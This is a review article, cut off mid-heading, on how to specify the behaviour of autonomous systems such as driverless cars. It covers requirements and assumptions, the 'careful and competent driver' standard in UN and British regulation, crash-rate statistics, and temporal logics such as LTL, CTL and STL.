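# Specifying the intended behaviour of autonomous systems: existing approaches and their gaps

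## What is a specification, and why is it hard to write one for an autonomous system?

A specification of an autonomous system describes what the system must do and what it must never do. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, uncrewed ships and care robots, choose their own actions with little or no human supervision. Engineers need the specification early. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that testing, mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and the automatic generation of control software all start from a specification.

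Waymo's driverless cars have made mistakes on real streets when coming up behind a school bus stopped at the kerb with its red lights flashing. In this example, the local law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped until the lights go out. Everyone wants the car to "behave properly", and a human learner would need little more instruction than that. An engineer also has to decide how far from the bus the car must halt, what it must do if the lights come on when it is already level with the rear bumper, and whether the rule binds oncoming traffic or traffic beyond a central barrier. The bus may have broken down, with its driver waving cars past. If the lights go out while a child is still in the road, the law as stated lets the car go. The car also has to infer that a school bus is there from camera images, using software that sorts the yellow shapes in them, and snow sometimes covers the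 lights.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Software engineers have a standard way of taking such a demand apart. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it in the 1990s, after what Zave describes as a period of puzzlement in which neither felt able to write a meaningful specification. Their starting point is a line between the machine, which someone is going to build, and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine will act on. Three kinds of statement follow, in the account that Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives:

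- A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to be true in the environment. It need not mention the machine.
- An environment assumption (E) is a statement about the environment that holds whatever the machine does.
- A specification (S) is a condition on what happens at the interface between the two, where the machine receives signals and issues commands.

The three belong together in one relation:

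E, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S, using no other knowledge of the world. If the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, people get what they wanted.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. This requirement is not yet a specification, because the software cannot sense an entry. It can sense a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave say a specification may mention only events that the software shares with its environment, constrain only events that the software controls, and use only conditions that depend on the past. To get from the requirement to a specification, they assume that nobody enters without first pushing the barrier and that nobody can push it while it is locked.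 The software must then lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, before the next visitor can push.

The school bus works the same way, here with invented numbers. The requirement is that the car strikes no child who is crossing to or from the bus. The software receives a signal from a detector of flashing red lights, and it controls the brakes. A crude specification has two clauses:

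- Whenever the detector signals flashing lights ahead, apply the brakes within 0.5 seconds.
- Whenever the detector signals flashing lights ahead, do not release the brakes.

These are the two forms to which, according to Jackson, engineers must be able to reduce any specification: cause an event within a set time, or do not permit an event. Now the assumptions:

- The car approaches at no more than 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h), and its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second.
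- The detector gives its signal whenever the lights are flashing and the bus is within 34 metres.
- Children cross only while the lights flash, and only within 6 metres of the bus.

The car travels 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 metres before it brakes and 13² / (2 × 4) ≈ 21.1 metres while braking, a total of 27.6 metres. It stops just over 6 metres short of the bus, clear of the children, so the requirement seems to follow.

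The requirement doesn't follow, because the assumptions allow the lights to start flashing when the car is 15 metres away, too close for it to stop in time. Someone must either add the assumption that bus drivers never do this, which is false, or change the specification so that the car slows down for every school bus it approaches. The relation is useful in practice largely because it helps find gaps like this. Other gaps arise when the deduction is valid but an assumption is false. For example, an assumption about braking may fail on ice, where a car that slows by only 1 metre per second every second needs 91 metres to make the same stop.

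The requirement itself may also be impossible for any machine to guarantee. A car cannot guarantee that it will never collide with a child, because a child can run into its side while it is stationary. Jackson and Zave's zoo example has the same problem. The zoo also wanted everyone who had paid to be able to enter, but a turnstile cannot guarantee this because a police cordon might block the way. Jackson and Zave settled for requiring that the machine not prevent entry.

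The requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls a deduction of this kind a satisfaction argument. He adds that its statements must be consistent with one another, because anything can be deduced from contradictory assumptions. He also sorts the assumptions by how reliable they are. Some are natural laws, and some are hypotheses that usually hold, such as a limit on how cold the weather gets. Others are expectations about people that the machine cannot enforce, such as the assumption about where and when children cross.

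A false assumption may have caused a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the braking logic relied on the unstated assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. However, on a wet runway an aircraft can skim over the water with its wheels still. He also describes a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning can also speed up the engine and release the handbrake when the driver has not pressed the accelerator.

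In both cases the software could meet its specification perfectly. The deduction can be exact, but E, the list of assumptions it relies on, is never complete, because any general statement about the physical world may have, as Jackson puts it, "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

Engineers choose where to draw the line between the machine and its environment. The example above put the detector in the environment and assumed that it works. In a driverless car, the detector is usually a neural network trained by the same company that develops the driving system, so the company must specify how the detector should behave and show that it does so.

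### Checking, and what "safe" means

Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, for example that the software brakes within 0.5 seconds of the signal. Validation is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, are what people need, so it should catch the lights that come on late. Assurance is the wider work of giving regulators and the public good grounds for confidence. It often ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, note that such an argument holds for a certain context and under certain assumptions, so any errors in E carry over to the safety case.

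"Safety" has two meanings, and people from different fields can misunderstand each other for some time before they notice. In computer science, a safety property states that something bad never happens, meaning that the system never enters a given set of states. Those states need not involve injury. A car that never moves satisfies every rule against passing school buses, so computer scientists pair safety with liveness, the property that something good eventually happens, such as arriving. In engineering, safety means that the risk of harm is acceptably low. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration committee that wanted the limit for uncrewed aircraft to be no stricter than the accepted fatality rate of general aviation, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours.

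A system can be safe in either sense without being safe in the other. Even if a car is proven never to pass a flashing bus under certain assumptions, it may still be too dangerous if those assumptions often fail. A car that rolls a few centimetres past its stopping point once in a million stops breaks the rule but may be acceptable. Sogokon and colleagues add that industry treats many requirements as safety-critical that a computer scientist would not classify as safety, including deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillations.

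Sogokon and colleagues also distinguish functional safety from nominal safety, following researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Functional safety deals with hazards that arise when hardware or software fails, and the standard ISO 26262 covers it for road vehicles. Nominal safety deals with whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when nothing has failed. If the brake controller fails as the car nears the bus, that is a functional safety problem, but if every part works and the planning software passes the bus anyway, that is a nominal safety problem. A detector that misses the lights in low sun fits neither category well, because nothing in it has broken and the decision based on its output may have been sound.

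### What autonomy changes

Lifts and turnstiles need specifications too, and Abeywickrama and colleagues concede that most of the difficulties they list also occur outside autonomous systems. They claim that autonomy makes these difficulties worse, and there are two good reasons to believe this.

One reason it is hard to write a specification for an autonomous system is the loss of the human operator. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides it into five functions: interpreting sensor data, keeping a model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting one's own behaviour. A thermostat does none of these. It switches at two temperatures, and its specification fits on one line. Much larger automated systems have avoided the difficulty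 because people handled the functions that were not automated. In a factory, for example, controllers run the production line while qualified staff supervise and coordinate.

When people operate a system, much of what they know never has to be written down. Luckcuck and colleagues observe that authorities certifying a piloted aircraft assume a competent crew. In a driving test, an examiner watches for breaches of the Highway Code (the British rules for road users) as he or she personally interprets it. Abeywickrama and colleagues find the same in medicine, where automated systems now read scans. The expertise of the humans who read them was never explicitly codified, so it is hard even to list the requirements for the software. Without a human operator, this knowledge must be written into the specification, or it will be left out without anyone noticing. Some aviation requirements refer to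 what a pilot of a certain skill can do, but Sogokon and colleagues judge that nobody can at present formalise such requirements, so referring to human ability is not an easy solution.

The other reason is that the system will meet situations its designers did not list. A car driven on streets for years will meet far more of these than a lift in its shaft. Luckcuck and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to capture every unsafe situation in advance. Adding probabilities to a model helps only in part, because a model checker (a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for violations) can explore only the behaviour someone has put into the model. Systems that learn raise a related question. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite drones that learn to land on a perch in gusty wind, and ask how anyone can specify what the drone should do when conditions go beyond its training.

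Developers usually respond by limiting the conditions they have to cover. They state an operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which they designed the system, and specify behaviour only inside it. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most driverless systems that companies have considered deploying depend on this. It makes the task manageable, but the broken-down bus and its waving driver can still appear in an ODD limited to dry suburban streets in daylight.

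### Ways of writing one

Methods for writing specifications fall into roughly seven families, and real projects mix them freely. The right-hand column shows what each family might contribute in the school bus example.

| Family | What people write down | At the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and natural-language standards | A standard of conduct in ordinary words | Drive as a careful and competent human would |
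| Formal logics | Formulas with an exact mathematical meaning | A formula built on "always" and "until", over the lights and the car's speed |
| Models of the environment | Limits on what the world and other people may do | The greatest speed at which a child steps into the road |
| Ranked rules | An order of priority for cases where rules conflict | Avoiding a child outranks keeping within the lane |
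| Ethical and social rules | Norms, with their exceptions | Do not creep forward in a way that frightens a child who is crossing |
| Requirements on learned components | Conditions on a trained part of the system | The detector misses flashing lights no more than once in a stated number of encounters, rain included |
| Rewards, examples or instructions | A goal from which the system learns or works out its behaviour | A penalty in training for passing the bus, or recordings of good human drivers |

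Earlier overviews each covered part of this range. Luckcuck and colleagues searched for research published between 2007 and 2018 on formal (mathematically based) methods for robots that act in the physical world. They surveyed 156 papers and judged 63 to be in scope. They left out detailed models of human behaviour, which they thought the formal methods of the time could not handle. Sogokon and colleagues also concentrated on formal specification. They covered road and air regulations, temporal logics (formal languages for statements about time), missions such as patrolling, and the tolerances of flight control, and gave neural networks one paragraph. They concluded in 2023 that neither industry nor regulators had widely adopted formal specifications.

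A paper by Abeywickrama and colleagues, revised in 2023, grew out of a September 2021 workshop within a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. They group systems by whether they involve one agent or several and whether humans interact with them, then set out ten open challenges, such as how to specify human behaviour where people and machines cooperate. They deliberately leave formalisation aside because they think researchers do not yet understand well enough what they would be formalising.

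## Is "drive like a careful and competent human" a usable specification?

Regulators have mostly specified automated driving by requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Unlike a list of rules, this standard applies even to situations that nobody anticipated. If a school bus has broken down and its driver is waving cars past, one can still ask what a careful driver would do. But an engineer cannot build to the standard until someone decides who this driver is, how fast they react and how hard they brake. In Jackson's terms, the standard is a requirement, and someone still has to derive a specification from it. People have done so for a few narrow situations, and their specifications differ enough to matter.

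### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. The regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two texts as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members mostly approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road, even if only on motorways, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

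Regulation 185 is not yet law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported an expected wait of about a month, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes a draft. The regulation counts as adopted and takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of that notice, by the end of January 2027.

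Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the central principle of the January 2026 draft, which makes two demands. The system must not pose an unreasonable risk to safety, and it must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human would. The first requirement is familiar in the car industry. ISO 26262, the standard on hardware and software failures, defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in a given context, and an earlier European Union rule for fully automated vehicles also demands freedom from unreasonable safety risks. The second requirement adds the human driver as a benchmark for this rather open idea. The two requirements are not equivalent, because a car might drive better than any careful human and still carry a risk that no human poses, such as a software fault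 that makes every car in a fleet fail at the same junction.

The regulation introduces the human driver only "as a general concept", which manufacturers must define in detail themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanatory text under which each manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer may model a reference driver, describe a good driver's behaviours and show that the car has them, or combine the two. Authorities are not to presume that any approach is better than another. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

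This freedom suits the rest of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This freedom also lets two manufacturers seek approval against different definitions of a careful driver. An approval authority can reject a weak definition, but the general phrase gives it no numerical threshold to cite.

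### Britain's draft principles

Britain has gone further in describing the driver in words. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. In judging this, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement's two aims under the Act are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport published the first draft in June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

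The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose four-year review led to the Act, had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it without driving especially well. The second standard is based on blame. Read literally, it would allow a car that never causes a collision but also never brakes for anyone else's mistake. Everyone who answered the consultation by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions divided beyond that. The Commissions' joint report has a heading for the view that all three standards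 were too low. When the then government proposed the careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

The draft turns the phrase into ten principles. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
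6. improve road safety for all, with no disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. take account of the territory where they operate

Several of these principles replace one vague phrase with another. Principle 3 calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action", but an engineer can't work out from that how far from the school bus to stop. Principle 10 is more definite than it looks. If a manufacturer compares its car with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. This comes close to defining the careful driver in terms a statistician could use.

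Other authorities define the driver by a qualification, which at least refers to people one can find and observe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment of automated lane keeping that defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British agency that runs driving tests has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

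The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports how 84 drivers and non-drivers interpreted "careful and competent" in six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous. One thought that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the best 5%. Some rural drivers preferred "safe and competent" because "careful" seemed subjective to them.

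Support nevertheless rose, with 37.9% of participants calling the phrase a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles before the workshops and 72.6% afterwards. During the workshops, participants saw a graph that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one, and the researchers found that people accepted the benchmark only when this was clear to them. The rise may therefore reflect the graph more than the words, and the sample was not meant to represent the country. When participants looked at descriptions of road incidents, they also tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided them. Almost any collision looks avoidable afterwards, so the careful driver people imagine after a crash may be much better than the one an engineer modelled beforehand.

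The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and the government does not appear to have published a response by early December. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from ITS UK, the industry body for transport technology, supports the draft but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027.

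### Turning the driver into numbers

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, shows what such definitions can look like. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car follows its lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and guidance attached to the regulation settles "preventable" with a simulated careful driver. When another car cuts in from the next lane, the simulated driver responds as follows:

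| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car starts to count as a risk | when it has drifted more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 s later |
| The driver begins to brake | a further 0.75 s later |
| Braking builds up to full strength | over 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the car cutting in is doing 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. The simulated driver does nothing for 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres. Braking until the two speeds match uses up another 3.6 metres. If the gap was more than 10 metres when the other car began to count as a risk, the simulated driver avoids the collision, so the system must avoid it too. If the gap was less, the collision counts as unpreventable.

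Whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on the reaction time chosen. The Department for Transport's other *Automated vehicles* paper (2026) summarises 80 replies to an earlier call for evidence, one of which mentions 1.6 seconds as the time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. With 1.6 seconds in place of 1.15, the simulated driver needs 12.5 metres. A careful driver who reacts in 1.15 seconds could therefore prevent a crash that begins from a gap of 11 metres, but one who takes 1.6 seconds could not.

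Regulation 157 also has a rule that constrains the system directly, with no human in it. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line, exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula describes a car that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the other car keeps a steady speed. In the example the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres at that later moment. This is a specification in Jackson's sense. An engineer can build to it, and a test track can check it.

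This precision limits the specification's scope. The simulated driver covers a car cutting in and a few similar motorway events, but not how to behave at a school bus. It also waits for the other car to drift before responding, whereas a good human driver might see that the next lane is blocked ahead and ease off before anyone moves. Anticipation of this kind was one of the qualities that workshop participants named most often.

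Waymo has built a more elaborate model of a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger as it develops. The driver's response time depends on how quickly events contradict what a driver would have expected, and Waymo's researchers fitted it to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. A car that slows gently ahead takes longer to register as a problem than one that swerves out suddenly.

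*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) compares Waymo's software with the NIEON driver model in reconstructions of fatal collisions. It measures how well each avoids a collision once a conflict has begun, but not how well each stays out of conflicts. In results from the same line of work that Waymo released in 2022, NIEON avoided 10 of 16 simulated collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%).

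NIEON represents a driver who watches the road more constantly than any real person, which makes it a stricter comparison than the average driver. But care involves more than attention and responses to conflicts, which are what NIEON models. It doesn't cover how a driver should behave before a conflict begins, such as whether to pass a parked school bus at 30 km/h or at 50. The Department for Transport is suitably cautious, writing that such an ideal driver may resemble the careful and competent one "under some definitions".

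### Counting crashes instead

A specification could set a target for results instead of referring to a hypothetical driver. Respondents suggested to the British government that automated vehicles should have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of them. The draft contains no such number, and the Department for Transport gives several reasons. Early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Crash figures are also available only after the event, so the minister would not have them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

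The problem of scale is easy to work out. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did so in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated fleet were exactly as deadly, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−0.0000000109 × n). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than that, one needs enough death-free miles to push this chance down to 5%:

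n = ln(20) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Britain's roads are safer, with roughly 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles, so the same test there would take about 600 million miles. Both figures assume that the cars cause no deaths. A single death raises the American figure to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles.

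In 2016 such distances looked out of reach, but Waymo has since covered a good part of them. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than for human drivers over that distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles, which also used Waymo's data, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the total had passed 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans").

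That total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not settle the question about deaths. The national rate counts everyone who dies in a crash, whoever caused it, and by that measure Waymo's record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. Kalra and Paddock put them at 77 per 100 million miles, so a difference shows up after millions of miles instead of hundreds of millions.

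Two doubts remain about what the injury figures show about a careful driver in Britain, one of which concerns location. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a committee report from October, is unconvinced that findings from American cities will carry over to London's complex road network. The committee also heard from a former head of San Francisco's transport agency, who questioned the operators' safety claims. Principle 10 reflects the same caution by requiring comparable locations.

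The comparison is also in doubt, because crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody records how many miles careful people drive. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver is much safer than careful drivers if they have half as many as average, but less safe if they have 90% fewer. The first case seems more likely, but we can't confirm it from the published figures.

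### Behaviour, results, or a higher bar

The Department for Transport prefers to define the standard by behaviour. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers are, and the roads will become safer. Examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle carries passengers, and investigators can apply the same standard to a single incident. People also naturally talk about driving in terms of behaviour, and in the workshops they spoke of anticipation and consideration but hardly mentioned casualty rates.

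This reasoning assumes that the behaviour examiners see predicts the behaviour they don't. A driving test lasts well under an hour, and it works because people are alike. A learner who copes with a busy roundabout will almost certainly also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, but nobody can assume that of software. Some respondents to the call for evidence made the related point that automated vehicles vary less than people do, so they might be consistently wrong in certain situations. Developers can use simulation to test a car in far more situations than any learner ever faces, but only in those that somebody thought to simulate.

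Crash rates miss some failures, which weakens the argument that an automated car need not drive like a person so long as fewer people get hurt. When Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, the company's injury rate was far below that of human drivers, and an illegal pass that hits nobody does not change the crash rate. Averages can also hide a transfer of risk from car occupants to cyclists, which principle 6 is partly meant to prevent. Developers also keep changing the software, so data from last year's driving is only indirect evidence about the current car.

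Neither kind of standard can replace the other, and the British scheme in practice uses both. A vehicle's behaviour determines whether it is allowed on the road, and the minister must then report each year on how the fleet has performed.

Many people want a higher standard than the careful driver. Some respondents to the call for evidence thought that matching human drivers meant accepting the present number of deaths, even though machines can see in every direction and never tire. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) similarly argued that the criteria in draft European rules should demand more than recent accident data show drivers already achieve. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey in which 36.8% of respondents would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and three in four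 would use one that was much safer.

The government replies that a higher bar would delay deployment and its safety benefits. This argument has some merit, because if careful drivers have half the crashes of average ones, rejecting a car that drives as well as a careful human leaves its would-be passengers with average drivers, at twice the risk. The argument is weaker where the car would replace a bus or an experienced taxi driver. It also assumes that the public would tolerate the crashes that a merely careful fleet would still have, which the survey gives some reason to doubt. Separately, one respondent worried that an overcautious car might provoke aggressive driving in the people around it.

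The government also replies that nobody has defined a standard higher than "careful and competent", but that standard has no agreed definition either, as respondents repeatedly said. The government's objection has some force when the standard is a list of behaviours, because many of the behaviours respondents suggested for the higher standard were also on the list for the lower one. It is much weaker when the standard is a model like the one in Regulation 157, because shortening the simulated driver's reaction time defines a higher standard. Cutting that time from 1.15 seconds to 0.5 would reduce the gap the driver needs in the example above from 10 metres to 6.4, and the system would then have to avoid every collision that began from a gap between 6.4 and 10 metres.

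## What can temporal logic and other formal languages express?

A reaction time of 1.15 seconds specifies how quickly a car must respond, but many rules also depend on the order of events. The school bus law requires drivers to stop and then stay stopped until the lights go out. For a computer to check this, "then" and "until" need exact meanings, which temporal logics provide. Computer scientists first used these logics to specify programs, and roboticists later adopted them to specify how robots move.

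### Linear temporal logic

The best-known temporal logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment. Three are enough for the school bus example: *flashing* (the bus's lights are flashing), *stopped* (the car is stationary) and *passing* (the car is driving past the bus). In LTL, a trace records one run as a sequence of steps and lists the propositions that are true at each step. A formula is true or false of a whole trace.

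Formulas use the ordinary signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if ... then), plus four operators for time:

| Formula | When it is true at a given step |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the following step |
| p U q ("until") | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p ("always") | p is true now and at every later step |

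The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines F p ("eventually p") as "true U p", where U means "until". It defines G p ("always p") as ¬F ¬p, since p always holds if there is never a step at which it fails.

An engineer might first write the school bus rule as a response pattern, a very common form in which one event must always lead to another:

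G (flashing → F stopped)

Whenever the lights are flashing, the car eventually stops. Here is a trace of a car that breaks the law:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *flashing* | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| *stopped* | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| *passing* | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The car stops behind the bus at step 3, drives past it at step 4 with the lights still flashing, and stops at a red light in the next street at step 6. If it meets no more school buses, this trace satisfies the formula. The stop at step 3 meets the requirement for steps 2 and 3, and the stop at the red light meets it for step 4. The stop at the red light would have been enough for all three steps, so the car didn't need to stop behind the bus.

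The second attempt uses "until":

G (flashing → (¬passing U ¬flashing))

The formula requires that whenever the lights are flashing, the car does not pass until they are off. The trace violates it because at step 2 the lights are flashing and the car passes before they go out.

This version also has a flaw. "Until" requires its second part to come true at some point, so if a bus breaks down and its lights never go out, the car violates the formula whatever it does. A weaker "until", written W, also allows the second part never to come true. Replacing U with W makes the formula equivalent to a simpler one, G (flashing → ¬passing), or "never pass while the lights are flashing". This formula still depends on how *passing* is defined. If the proposition is true whenever the car is alongside the bus, a car that is already alongside when the lights come on breaks the rule with no chance to obey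 it.

The simple formula is a safety property, so any trace that violates it does so at a definite step, such as step 4 above. The response formula is a liveness property. No finite part of a trace can violate it, because the car might still stop later, even after ten years of driving without stopping.

Engineers can nest the operators. G F *charger* means that the robot keeps returning to its charger, and F G *charger* means that it eventually stays there forever. The position of a negation also matters. G ¬*wet* requires that the robot is never on a wet floor, while ¬G *wet* requires only that it does not stay there forever. "Next" needs care because its meaning depends on what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues list three conventions, under which a new step begins when some proposition changes, when the robot enters a new cell of its map, or after a fixed interval.

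### What remains possible

An LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, so it cannot express what a system could have done but didn't. For example, LTL cannot express the requirement that a survey drone must always be able to return to base. If the drone flies too far to get back on its remaining battery and lands safely on a hillside, the trace does not show when returning became impossible. The LTL formula G F *base* does not capture the requirement either, because it requires the drone to keep returning, even if its operators want it to stay out and keep watching.

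Computation tree logic (CTL) deals with this by looking at the whole tree of possible futures. It adds two signs, A for "on every path from here" and E for "on at least one path from here". The drone's requirement becomes

AG EF base

CTL can express the requirement that, at every point on every path, there is at least one way to continue that reaches the base. The flight to the hillside violates this requirement as soon as the drone goes too far to return. However, Sogokon and colleagues note that CTL cannot express the LTL formula F G *base*, which requires the drone to eventually reach the base and stay there. A larger logic, CTL*, includes both CTL and LTL.

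### Deadlines, distances and margins

A car has brakes and a speed, but LTL has only steps and true-or-false statements. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which works on quantities that vary continuously and attaches time limits to the operators. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 0.5 + 13 / 4 = 3.75 seconds to react and stop. A matching rule in STL would be

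G (flashing → F[0,4] speed ≤ 0)

Whenever the lights are flashing, the car stops within 4 seconds. Several minutes later, the car can no longer rely on a red light, but it still needs the rule against passing.

STL can also measure how well a trace satisfies a formula. This measure is the robustness value, and a few rules define it, given for example in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026):

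- For "signal ≥ c", take the signal minus c. For "signal ≤ c", take c minus the signal.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values. For "or", take the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest value over the time interval. For "eventually", take the largest.

Suppose that a delivery robot must always stay at least 5 metres from a parked aircraft, so that the formula is G (distance ≥ 5), and that someone measures the distance once a second:

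| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 9.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Distance minus 5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | **0.4** | 1.2 |

The smallest margin is 0.4, so the robustness value is 0.4 metres. If the distance at 3 seconds had been 4.7 metres, the value would have been −0.3. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the size of the value as approximately how far one can disturb the signal before the verdict changes. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, a margin of 0.4 metres is too small to show that the robot kept the required distance. The table also leaves out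 what happened between the measurements.

The robustness value depends only on the worst moment. A robot that comes within 4.7 metres for an instant gets the same −0.3 as one that spends an hour at that distance, which is one reason to look for alternatives based on averages. The value also mixes units. Suppose a rule requires the robot to stay 5 metres away and below 3 metres per second, and its smallest margins are 0.4 metres and 1 metre per second. The robustness value is then 0.4, the distance margin. If an engineer records distances in centimetres instead, the margins become 40 and 1, so the robustness value is 1, the speed margin. Someone has to choose how many metres of distance should count the same as one metre per second, because the logic does not specify this.

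### A model inside the formula

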